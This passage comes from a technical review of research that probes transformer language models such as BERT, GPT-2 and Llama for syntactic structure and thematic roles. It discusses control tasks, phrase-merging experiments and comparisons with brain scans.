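All of these probes learned from thousands of parsed sentences, so the earlier concern that a probe might do the parsing itself applies to them. For instance, a probe might have memorized that "the" attaches to a nearby noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the control tasks described earlier. For dependency links, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "cats" drew the last rule, it attached to the final word in every sentence. No knowledge of English helps with this, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing the rule for each word. They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo:

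| Probe | Real heads (%) | Arbitrary heads (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear (one matrix relates the two words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The probe with one hidden layer learned arbitrary attachments slightly better than it learned English grammar, so its 92.3 percent accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. The simpler bilinear probe was more selective but still memorized a lot. When Hewitt and Liang randomly blanked out parts of its input during training, its selectivity rose to 16.7. The contrast between probes was sharper for parts of speech. A linear probe and a one-hidden-layer network were almost equally accurate, at 97.2 and 97.3 percent, but their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5.

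Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the language model. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have this small advantage because word identity is easier to recover from it.

Control tasks only detect whether a probe has memorized individual words. A probe might also learn general patterns, such as linking neighboring words. Comparing the results with those from a random network helps account for this, because a probe could learn the same patterns from random activations. In that comparison, the structural probe scores almost 23 points higher on the trained network.

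Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argued that to learn what information a model could use, one should build the probe like the part of the model that would use it. Attention is the only part of a transformer that reads from other tokens, so they trained a probe with exactly the form of one attention head. They estimated that it takes 31.2 bits of information, or about 31 yes-or-no answers, to pick out the tree of an average English sentence in their data. Their probe extracted 28.0 of those bits from BERT. A restricted version, modeled on the structural probe, extracted only 23, so the structural probe may understate how much information is available. The full probe extracted much less from an untrained network.

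This answers part of the objection, because a probe no more complex than one of the model's own components can extract the tree. But Pimentel and colleagues also examined BERT's actual attention heads, and none produced weights that strongly resembled a dependency tree. The relations may be divided among the heads, with each head tracking a few. Or BERT may make little use of the information, a question Pimentel and colleagues leave open.

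### Nonsense words and distant words

A probe could also use word meaning as a shortcut. In a sentence that contains "chef", "store" and "cooked", it could link "chef" to "cooked" because chefs cook, without using the grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removes this cue by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary sentences with invented words of the same grammatical form. This produces sentences like "The plonts in the grib vasked a dreel", which an English speaker can parse without understanding. The correct tree stays the same, so a probe that relies only on grammar should score as well as before.

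Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on normal text from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested them on both versions of the sentences. One probe used the same distance formula as the structural probe but was trained directly to produce the right spanning tree. Its scores fell by an average of 15.4 points, though for BERT it stayed 20.4 points above a probe on context-free word vectors with position information. The structural probe did worse. On the correlation between predicted and true distances, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53 percent, and GPT-2 fell just below the chain of neighbors.

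Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained only on normal words and may have relied on meaning because it was available. A probe trained on nonsense might do better, but there were too few invented words to train one. The safest reading is that word meaning contributes substantially to ordinary UUAS scores, and that a good part of BERT's score remains without it.

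The probes also lose accuracy when linked words are far apart in the sentence. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested the structural and polar probes on sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb. Three intervening words cut accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten the probes did no better than the raw activations. Both probes still beat the baselines overall, and the polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe as the distance between subject and verb grew.

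How predictable a word was in its context made little difference. This can be reconciled with the nonsense experiment because an unexpected real word still has a meaning and a usual part of speech, which an invented word lacks.

An average score can hide failures on long links, because many links in English are short and joining neighboring words gets almost half of all links right. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) therefore scores each of 42 relation types separately. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tracks how parts of the tree form from layer to layer.

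### A difference that tree distance does not predict

A probe trained on dependency trees can only be graded on dependency trees, but it may respond to other structure in the activations. For example, dependency trees don't mark phases, which in Chomsky's Minimalist Program are stretches of structure that the grammar completes and then largely closes to further operations. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for traces of phases in 13 decoder models, which predict each word from the words before it. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

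They built 1,000 sets of three questions. In one set, all three questions begin with "What did she" and then continue differently:

| Version | Rest of the question |
|---|---|
| Bare | see him eat? |
| Infinitival | expect him to eat? |
| Finite | think he ate? |

They trained structural probes on ordinary sentences and used them to measure the distance between the lower subject ("him" or "he") and the lower verb ("eat" or "ate"). In their analysis, these two words are one link apart in all three questions, so a probe that registered only tree distance should give the same value each time. Instead, the finite pair was closer than the bare pair, and the infinitival pair was farther apart, in most layers of each of the 13 models. The differences were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3, compared with distances of around 2 to 3 for the bare pair.

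The extra word "to" could explain why the infinitival pair is farther apart, but not why the finite pair is closer, since "he ate" and "him eat" are both adjacent. The idea that more structure means more distance can't explain this either, because finite clauses have more structure than bare ones. Chen and Chin propose that a finite clause encloses its subject and verb in one completed phase, and that models represent words in the same phase as closer together. They acknowledge that the second claim is an added assumption, because phase theory is about grammatical operations, not vectors.

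They also tested whether the meaning of the upper verb explained the result by using "expect" in both clauses ("What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?"). The finite pair was again closer in every model. Agreement between "he" and "ate" could still have explained this, so they used activation patching, replacing the activation at "expect" with one from a "think" sentence without changing any words. If the models track phases, "him" and "eat" should move closer together while "what" and "him" move apart, and the opposite swap should reverse both changes. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. This shows that the upper verb's activation affects these distances, but Chen and Chin did not test whether the distances affect the models' output.

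Ordinary tree distance may still explain these results. On some analyses, "him" in "expect him to eat" is attached to "expect", which puts it two links from "eat". Chen and Chin mention this analysis, and they checked with an automatic parser that the distance stayed constant. But the probes were trained on a hand-annotated corpus. If its annotators attached "him" to the upper verb in both bare and infinitival clauses, tree distance would make the finite pair the closest, and "to" could account for the remaining difference. Patching doesn't rule out this explanation, because changing the upper verb could also change the attachment. However, it would place "what" and the lower subject closer together in finite clauses, and the probes put them farther apart in every model. The finished tree may be the wrong standard for that pair, though, because a decoder computes its activation at "he" before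 it reaches "ate". Comparing the probes' distances with the corpus's own annotation of such clauses would help settle this.

### The record across 337 articles

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models that appeared by the end of July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information, and the rest had mixed or negative results. Studies that compared layers most often found the strongest results in the middle of the network, though usually with some information in other layers too. The probes described above fit this pattern, working best on BERT-large around layers 15 and 16 of 24.

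The 85 percent is a share of studies, not a measure of how much structure the probes recovered. A study could count as a success even with a complex probe and no control task. Graichen and colleagues also warn that publication bias may have inflated the figure. Success rates hardly varied across grammatical phenomena, but the models' actual performance varied more, which is another reason to doubt that a successful probe indicates how well a model has mastered a construction.

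The evidence is also narrower than the number of articles suggests. Sixty-nine percent of the articles tested only English, whose fairly rigid word order helps a probe more than many other languages would. BERT accounts for 30 percent of the results, or 58 percent with its variants included. Unlike a decoder's activation, BERT's activation at a subject can reflect a verb that comes later. This difference may partly explain why Diego-Simón and colleagues' polar probe scored lower on Llama 2 and Mistral.

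Graichen and colleagues classify 81 percent of the work as purely observational, meaning the researchers measured activations without changing them. They counted 27 probing studies on models like BERT in 2022 and 11 in 2023, and suggest that growing awareness of the method's limits may be one reason for the drop.

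## Phrases as units in sentence vectors and pooled activations

In the dependency tree for "Cats in cities chase mice", the phrase "cats in cities" is a branch, but "chase mice" is not, because the branch that starts at "chase" is the whole sentence. A constituency tree, which groups words into nested phrases, gives that verb phrase a place of its own:

```
sentence
├── noun phrase                  cats in cities
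│   ├── cats
│   └── prepositional phrase     in cities
└── verb phrase                  chase mice
```

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, compared dependency and constituency trees for the same newspaper sentences. They found that 97 percent of the word groups in the dependency trees also appeared in the constituency trees, but only 54 percent of the groups in the constituency trees appeared in the dependency trees. Even a perfect dependency probe would therefore miss almost half of the phrases in the constituency trees.

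Linear probes can recover much of the richer tree. For each pair of neighboring words, one of Arps and colleagues' probes predicted the type of the smallest phrase that contains both, and another predicted how much deeper or shallower that phrase lies than the one for the previous pair. A third identified one-word phrases. Together these predictions determine a tree. On RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the trees reached an F1 score of 82.6 percent, against 51.4 percent for a baseline with random weights. (F1 penalizes both missing phrases and wrongly added ones.)

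The probes for phrase type and depth take two activations as input, and they worked significantly better when Arps and colleagues concatenated the two vectors than when they averaged them. So a probe can find where a phrase begins and ends even if no single vector represents the phrase.

### Phrase patterns in one vector

Nastase and Merlo (2024), in *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, looked for phrase information in one vector per sentence. The vector was the activation of Electra, another relative of BERT, at a special token that often serves as a summary of the sentence. Their 14,336 artificial sentences each have a subject noun phrase, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase. Each phrase is singular or plural, and the verb agrees with the subject, so there are 14 possible patterns, with two for sentences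 without a prepositional phrase, four for those with one and eight for those with two.

To test whether the pattern can be recovered from the vector, they trained a network to compress the vector's 768 numbers to five and expand those five into the vector of a different sentence with the same pattern. Training pushed the output toward that sentence and away from six others with different patterns. Retaining the input's words does not help with this task, so the five numbers have to carry the pattern, although the network never receives the patterns' names. On test sentences it reached an F1 of 0.997, while guessing would be right one time in seven.

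Nastase and Merlo then asked which parts of the vector the network used. The first stage of their network arranges the 768 numbers in a grid of 32 rows and 24 columns, divides the grid into six regions, and applies 40 filters to each, which gives 240 intermediate values. Normally, each of these values can influence all five final numbers, which makes the flow of information hard to trace. Targeted sparsification lets each value influence only one. Even with this restriction, F1 fell only to 0.977.

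With the paths separated, Nastase and Merlo compared patterns that differ in one respect, such as an extra phrase or a plural in place of a singular. They discarded 83 of the 240 values because these were distributed the same way for every pattern. Among the rest, a few combinations of filter and region accounted for the clear differences. Much of the information seemed to come from the bottom two rows of the grid, which hold 48 of the 768 numbers. They concluded that phrase information is in specific regions of the vector and not spread over all of it.

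The scores are good evidence that the pattern can be extracted, but weaker evidence of where it is located. A trained network may rely on one sufficient region even if other regions carry the same information. Blanking out the bottom two rows and retraining the network would show whether the pattern can also be extracted from the rest of the vector.

The same compressed vectors also helped with puzzles that require choosing the sentence that completes a series. In one set of puzzles, grammatically similar phrases have different roles, such as what someone sprays and where they spray it. Sparsification did not sharply reduce performance on this set either, which suggests that Electra's vectors carry some information about roles as well as phrase types.

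*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025), a later paper by the same authors, makes it less likely that the vector contains the pattern as such. It repeats the phrase test on four models, with three different vectors for each sentence: the special token's activation, the average over all tokens, and the activation of one randomly chosen token. The random token's activation alone gave an F1 of 0.997 in both BERT and Electra. A network trained on Electra's averages also scored 0.999 on its special tokens, even though the two kinds of vector are almost perpendicular. The relevant information therefore has much the same form in both.

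Based on earlier experiments in several languages, Nastase and Merlo argue that the vectors hold clues, such as phrase boundaries and grammatical number, from which the phrase pattern can be assembled. They don't conclude that the models form an abstract representation of the pattern. The random-token result also counts against treating a token's vector as the vector of its own phrase, because if a sentence's pattern can be recovered from the activation at "gardens", that activation carries information about much more than "in the gardens".

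One model, DeBERTa, failed the test. It never scored above 0.33, and some of its scores were close to the one in eight expected from guessing in this version. It had done well on other grammatical tests, so the information may be present in a form that the network used in the test doesn't pick up. Nastase and Merlo suggest that DeBERTa's design, which handles a word's content and position separately, may explain the result.

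### Averaging sentences that share a structure

Researchers can also isolate a sentence's pattern without training a network to find it. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) worked mainly with the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They collected about 2,100 English sentences of six to ten words that follow 96 templates, each a fixed sequence of parts of speech. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" share a template. Averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same template should cancel their different meanings and keep what they have in common.

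If x is the vector of a sentence and s is the average for its template, Acevedo and colleagues removed the part of x that points along s:

x − (x·s / s·s) s

They left each sentence out of the average they removed from it. They measured how similar sentences with the same template were by checking whether two matched sets of sentences had the same nearest neighbors. The measure is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 if all the nearest neighbors match. When they concatenated the activations of the last six tokens, the measure was above 0.7 at every layer. It fell considerably when they removed the template averages. Removing a different template's average usually lowered it less, but not in the middle layers, and they don't explain this exception.

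The effect on two simple readouts was more clear-cut. One was a linear probe that had to name a sentence's template. The other searched for the sentence's paraphrase and counted as correct if the paraphrase was among the three most similar candidates. For comparison, Acevedo and colleagues also made an average for each sentence's meaning from its translations into six languages. At the best layer for each readout, the results were:

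| Removed from the vector | Template named (%) | Paraphrase found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Average for its own template | 10 | 90 |
| Average for another template | 81 | 85 |
| Average of its translations | 85 | 66 |
| Average of another sentence's translations | 85 | 83 |

A single direction per template thus accounts for most of what a linear probe can recover about the template. The separation of structure from meaning is less certain, because removing the template average slightly improved the paraphrase search but made paraphrases noticeably less similar by the nearest-neighbor measure.

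The toy tensor product code shows why such an average reveals little about the individual parts of a sentence. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" share a template, so they share an average. Removing it gives:

```
                    code       average      remainder

cats chase dogs     1  0       1  0.5       0  -0.5
                    1  1       1  0.5       0   0.5

dogs chase cats     1  1       1  0.5       0   0.5
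                    1  0       1  0.5       0  -0.5
```

The average contains an equal blend of cats and dogs in each role. All the information about who chased whom is in the remainders, which are exact opposites for the two sentences. An atomic code would also have a template average, as would a code that added one arbitrary vector for each template. The experiment shows that sentences with the same overall pattern share a direction, but not that "the weary traveler" has a vector that could be moved into another sentence.

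If the averages for templates with and without a prepositional phrase always differed by about the same vector, that would be evidence of a reusable code for the phrase. Acevedo and colleagues did not make this comparison.

A template may be identifiable without any encoding of phrases. If the activation at each token reveals that token's part of speech, six activations side by side give most of a template without grouping any words. Sentences with the same template can also group their words differently. Acevedo and colleagues point out that "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same parts of speech, in the same order, as "I liked the twist in the plot", but "with a spoon" goes with the eating and "in the plot" goes with the twist. They checked examples of every template and found that most templates had a single structure. That makes the templates a reasonable stand-in for structure, but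 for the same reason the experiment can't distinguish a code for phrases from a code for sequences of parts of speech. They also didn't test whether removing an average changes the text that the model generates.

### Merging the tokens of a phrase

Testing whether a model uses phrases as units requires changing its activations while it runs. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) did this in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* with a method they call Constituent-Aware Pooling. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations of all the tokens in a word or phrase with one vector and let the remaining layers run on the shortened sequence. They reasoned that if the model already had a stable representation of the phrase at that layer, merging the phrase's tokens should reduce its performance only slightly.

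They tested eight models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model read a dictionary definition followed by "is called a" and had to supply the word. In the others, it had to give a synonym or a more general term, such as "animal" for "cat". Each answer was a single token. They scored each model only on items it had answered correctly without merging, so every loss is measured from 100 percent.

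Aljaafari and colleagues found that averaging the tokens within each word did limited damage on definitions but much more on synonyms. On definitions, Llama 3 8B lost 25 percentage points when the tokens were merged near the first layer, 6 a quarter of the way up, 3 at three quarters and 2 at the last layer. On synonyms, it lost 99.9, 83.5, 50.6 and 10 points at the same depths. This may be partly because merging removed about 21 percent of the tokens in the synonym prompts but only 10 percent in the definition prompts.

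Merging whole phrases, as identified by an automatic parser, was far more harmful even on definitions. These are the losses in percentage points when they averaged the tokens:

| Model | Near first layer | One quarter | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 93.9 | 87.9 | 78.7 | 45.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 89.9 | 78.2 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 91.2 | 76.8 | 58.0 | 26.8 |
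| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95.8 | 84.7 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 94.4 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 62.2 |

Aljaafari and colleagues give no phrase-level figures for Gemma and Llama because merging made their output unusable.

They infer that no single layer composes the meaning of a phrase. They think training to predict the next token rewards a model for keeping tokens separate and combining them gradually across many layers, so merging them early interrupts this. They also conclude that larger models are more fragile, which mostly holds for the Qwen models, but GPT-2 large lost less than GPT-2 small at every depth.

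There is a simpler possible explanation. An average of several activations may be a vector unlike any the model normally computes, and later layers may fail on it whether or not the phrase was already a unit. Aljaafari and colleagues tested for this with three variants of word-level merging, using models they had fine-tuned on the definition task. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed correct after merging a quarter of the way up, averaged over four ways of combining the tokens:

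| Variant | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 3B | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged by word | 67.4 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Merged by word, original vector length restored | 58.5 | 67.1 | 95.0 |
| Merged in random groups | 23.8 | 39.0 | 37.0 |
| Merged by word, then repeated to fill the original positions | 21.2 | 3.0 | 9.7 |

Restoring the vectors' length never helped much, so abnormal length is probably not the main problem. Merging random groups of tokens did much more harm than merging the pieces of real words. Aljaafari and colleagues take this as confirmation that the losses reflect linguistic structure and not abnormal activations. But averaging unrelated tokens probably also produces more abnormal vectors, so abnormal activations, the simpler explanation, would produce the same ranking.

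The repeated version is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. It contains the same merged vectors as the ordinary version, only copied, so it loses no further information, yet accuracy collapsed. They take this as a sign that models rely on distinct features at each token. The collapse also suggests that an unusual arrangement of activations can by itself ruin a model's output. Shortening the sequence disturbs the arrangement too, by changing the positions of later tokens, and they acknowledge that this may contribute to the losses. They ran these controls only for words, not for phrases, where the losses were much larger.

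The last-layer results are another reason for caution. Little or no computation remains at that layer to combine words into phrases, but averaging activations within each phrase still lowered Qwen2.5 3B's score by 62 points, while keeping only the last token of each phrase lowered it by 2. The larger drop probably occurs because the model predicts its answer from the activation at the prompt's final token, and averaging blends that activation with its neighbors. If so, the drop is unrelated to whether the model had composed the definition's phrases.

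The decline in losses with depth is also ambiguous. Gradual composition would produce it, but the final token also collects information from the rest of the prompt at each layer, so damage to the other tokens matters less in later layers. Three quarters of the way up, keeping only the last token of each phrase lowered Qwen2.5 3B's score by 40 points, compared with 75 for averaging. That could mean that phrase-final tokens already held much of their phrases' content, or that the end of the prompt already held it.

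The experiments show that these models cannot work with one simple summary vector per phrase, especially in the early layers. A better test of where phrases become units would replace a phrase's activations with those of another phrase of the same length from a real sentence. The model would have computed each new vector itself, and the number of tokens would stay the same.

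## Testing for who did what to whom

Even a model that grouped every phrase correctly could still confuse attacker and victim. In "The tiger punched the panther", the tiger is the agent, the one who acts, and the panther is the patient, the one the action affects. Linguists call these thematic roles. They differ from grammatical roles such as subject and object, as a passive sentence shows:

| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient |
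|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | tiger | tiger | panther |
| The panther was punched by the tiger | panther | tiger | panther |
| The panther punched the tiger | panther | panther | tiger |

The first two sentences describe the same event with different subjects, while the last two have the same subject but describe opposite events. A reader has to combine noun order with verb form to find the agent. In plain active sentences the agent comes first, which limits what we can conclude from a decoder, discussed in a later section, that rebuilds subject-verb-object sentences perfectly.

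Plausibility can also reveal the roles, as in "The ball was kicked by the boy". Careful experiments therefore use reversible sentences, in which either participant could plausibly have performed the action. In "The tiger punched the panther", the reverse is about as plausible, so the roles can only be determined from the grammar.

### Role reversals and passives in four models

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 94 reversible sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and four variants of each. They took one vector per sentence from BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon (an open model from 2023), using the activation at the special summary token for BERT and at the period for the others. They measured the cosine similarity between each original sentence and its variants. For comparison, 117 people rated the similarity of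 pairs from 24 of the 94 sets on a scale from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical).

All four models ranked the variants in the same order, which was not the order people gave. Here 1 means most similar to the original:

| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Roles reversed: The author saved the lawyer | 1 | 3 (tie) |
| Passive: The author was saved by the lawyer | 2 | 1 (tie) |
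| Synonyms: The attorney rescued the writer | 3 | 1 (tie) |
| All three changes: The attorney was rescued by the writer | 4 | 3 (tie) |

People grouped the sentences by who saved whom. In the models, the sentence with the opposite meaning was closer to the original than the passive with the same meaning was. This held across layers, and averaging the activations of all tokens gave similar results.

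Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' sentence vectors more than thematic roles do. Shared words may also contribute. The reversed sentence has the same words as the original, and the passive adds only "was" and "by". Denning and colleagues suggest that shared words explain why both variants were closer to the original than the one with synonyms.

### Why low similarity does not mean missing roles

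A vector can identify the agent perfectly while its overall similarities mostly reflect something else. Suppose an activation has four numbers. The first three are 1 in active sentences and −1 in passive ones, and the last is 1 if the tiger punched and −1 if the panther did:

```
The tiger punched the panther            1   1   1   1
The panther punched the tiger            1   1   1  -1
The panther was punched by the tiger    -1  -1  -1   1
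```

The first sentence is more similar to its role reversal (cosine similarity 0.5) than to its own passive (−0.5), the same ordering that Denning and colleagues found. Yet a linear probe on the last number would identify the agent correctly every time. Denning and colleagues rescaled each unit so that a few units with large values could not dominate the comparison, but that would not change this example, where voice outweighs role because it takes up more units.

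Similarity therefore measures how much of the vector's variation comes from the roles. The roles are decodable if some decoder can recover them from the vector, however small their share of that variation. A later layer might use only that small share. Denning and colleagues accept this distinction and describe the roles' influence as weak, not absent.

### A comparison with brain scans

The same distinction limits what a brain-imaging study can show about transformers. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, scanned 30 people in a 7-tesla MRI machine while they read 108 sentences. (James Fodor is not the Fodor who argued against connectionism in 1988.) The sentences came in six groups of 18, and sentences within a group shared many words. One group was based on "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and included a version in which the director brought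 the cameraman to the equipment.

Fodor and colleagues computed how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of sentences, and how similar each model's representations were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities, controlling for sentence length. A model that treats the same pairs as similar as the brain does would get a high positive score. They also had 502 other people rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. These are the correlations for the 918 pairs within groups, with the brain data taken from regions that specialize in language:

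| Model | With brain responses | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, mean correlation | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The two models that encode relations explicitly fit the brain data better than the transformers, although all the correlations were small. The advantage depends on comparing sentences with similar words. Across all 5,778 pairs, the role-based model's correlation was only 0.009 higher than the transformers', and one of the study's reviewers pointed out that a transformer fit best.

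The journal *eLife* called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled and that some analyses could be more thorough. A reviewer pointed out that the relation-based models fit best in the visual cortex and that their fit elsewhere shrank after a control for visual activity, so the sentences' appearance may explain part of the fit. (Fodor and colleagues reply that this control reduced the transformers' correlations more than those of the relation-based models.) The reviewer also noted that the same graphs of relations correlated positively or negatively with brain activity depending on how similarity was measured.

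A reviewer of the first version of *When word order matters* objected that a poor fit does not imply that transformers fail to encode syntax, because their vectors may also represent many other things. Fodor and colleagues agree, writing that their results concern the geometry of the representations and do not show that transformers lack information about roles.

Fodor and colleagues found that people's similarity ratings had a correlation of about zero with the brain data on these pairs, even though the raters clearly noticed when roles were swapped. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Either way, correlation with this brain data can't be used to test whether a system represents the roles, since human judgments that reflect the roles also score about zero. When Fodor and colleagues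 asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's ratings, higher than any other method. The role-based model that fit the brain data best got its role labels from GPT-4, which is itself a transformer.

Researchers have also looked for the bindings themselves in brain data. Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, reanalyzed scans of 25 people reading sentences like "The cat chased the dog", half of them passive. They modeled each response as the sum of one pattern for the agent and one for the patient, and concluded that the two kinds of pattern overlap in the brain instead of occupying separate regions. Their model is compatible with both a tensor product representation and an atomic code, because they left open how the pattern for cat-as-agent relates to the one for cat-as-patient. The effects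 were small, generally 1 or 2 percentage points above chance.

### Looking for roles in part of the vector

In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues searched for information about roles that only some of a model's units might encode. In the first experiment, a classifier could identify two sentences with matching roles just by checking that their nouns were in opposite orders and that exactly one sentence contained "by". To prevent such shortcuts, Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of sentences about giving, each with 12 structures. The structures included "The man gave the woman the milk", "The milk was given to the woman by the man" and "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". Each structure also had a version with the two people swapped, for a total of 1,200 sentences.

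Overall similarity again reflected the roles only weakly. Denning and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many of three grammatical features differed, including active or passive voice. When one feature differed, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon placed sentences with matching roles slightly closer together, but BERT did not. When two or three differed, no model did, and GPT-2 placed sentences with mismatched roles closer together. People still rated sentences with matching roles as more similar, though less uniformly than before. On pairs that differed in one or two features, 70.3 percent of participants did so.

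Denning and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same roles or opposite ones. The input was the difference between the two sentence vectors. They trained each classifier on 10 structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two.

Most layers scored below 60 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent. The best was layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 59.4 to 66.7 percent. Its scores ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on the structures in the test, and in nearly 35 percent of the tests it did no better than chance.

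BERT's attention heads did better. An attention head assigns weights that determine how much information each token takes from the others, and Denning and colleagues gave the classifier ten of these weights per sentence. The best head, in layer 11, reached 79 percent and did about equally well regardless of how much the two sentences differed in grammar. They tested only BERT this way because tokens in the other models cannot attend to later ones.

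### What a linear classifier of pairs can detect

The low scores for sentence vectors would be stronger evidence if a linear classifier could do the task in principle. With a fixed order of subtraction, it can't, even if every vector names the agent perfectly. Suppose each sentence vector is a single number, 1 if the man gave the milk and −1 if the woman did. Subtracting the passive sentence's number from the active one's gives:

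| Giver in the active sentence | Giver in the passive sentence | Difference | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| man (1) | man (1) | 0 | same |
| woman (−1) | woman (−1) | 0 | same |
| man (1) | woman (−1) | 2 | different |
| woman (−1) | man (1) | −2 | different |

A linear classifier of one number is a cutoff, and no cutoff separates the two zeros from 2 and −2, so the best possible score is three out of four. This is a version of the classic XOR problem. Multiplying the two numbers would solve it, since the product is 1 for matching roles and −1 for opposite ones, but a linear classifier can't multiply its inputs.

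Longer vectors don't help. Let A₁ and A₂ be the vectors for the two versions of one structure, and B₁ and B₂ those for another. Then

(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) = (A₁ − B₂) + (A₂ − B₁)

The left side adds the two pairs with the same roles, and the right side adds the two with opposite roles. Any linear classifier therefore gives the two sides equal total scores. If both same-role pairs score above the cutoff, at least one opposite-role pair must too. Denning and colleagues also tried placing the two vectors side by side instead of subtracting them, which has the same limit.

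Each of their tests consisted of such groups of four, so no average could exceed 75 percent if the classifier always received the two structures in the same order. Both the 99.5 percent for GPT-2 and the 79 percent for BERT's attention head are higher, so the order must have varied, probably in a way that helped reveal the answer. For example, if the opposite-role pairs always had the man's version first, both differences in the table would be 2, and a cutoff of 1 would be right every time. Denning and colleagues do not specify the order in their description of the method. Until someone checks it, both the low and the high scores are weak evidence about whether roles are present.

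Examining the attention weights directly avoids this problem. In the best head, the verb and the word for the object given both attended more to the agent than to the patient, and patients attended more to agents than agents did to patients. These patterns held across most of the structures, whichever noun was the subject. A head computes each weight from the activations of the two tokens involved, so if the weights depend on the roles, those activations must already contain information about the roles. That makes BERT's token activations a better place to look for role information than its summary vector. Denning and colleagues did not test whether this head affects BERT's predictions.

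### Roles in larger models

BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and have little more than 100 million parameters, while Llama 2 and Persimmon date from 2023 and have 7 and 8 billion. All four are small and old by the standards of 2026. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. They also asked a simpler question, whether a given person is the agent or the patient, which a linear probe can answer from one sentence.

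The test uses 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. In each family of four sentences, each person is the agent twice and the patient twice, and comes first once in each role. A similar family, given as an illustration, consists of "The doctor treated the lawyer", "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", "The lawyer treated the doctor" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". Other families use relative clauses, verbs of giving, and sentences like "It was the doctor who ...".

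This design separates role from voice and word order. The materials in *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) do not separate role from voice. In a network trained on sentence vectors, the paper found a unit that distinguishes subjects that act from subjects that undergo the action. The same unit also distinguishes active sentences from passive ones, so it might track either role or voice.

When trained and tested on the same pair of people, Dawlah and colleagues' linear probes identified the role at the last token of the sentence with 98.9 percent accuracy in Qwen, 97.5 in the smaller Gemma and 97.8 in the larger one. A weighted sum of "the doctor comes first" and "the verb is passive" can't produce the answer, for the same reason that the classifier of pairs fails. Some earlier step must have combined the two facts, and the last token's activation holds the result in a form that a linear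 probe can use.

The probes failed when Dawlah and colleagues trained them on two pairs of people and tested them on the third. Accuracy at the last token was 28.3 percent, well below chance, which they attribute to the setup of the test. The probes would be expected to fail even if the model had a shared code for roles, because the label depends on which person the experimenters chose as the target, and nothing in "The driver thanked the passenger" indicates whether that is the driver or the passenger. A probe that has learned to distinguish sentences where the doctor is the agent from those where the nurse is the agent therefore cannot determine which label applies.

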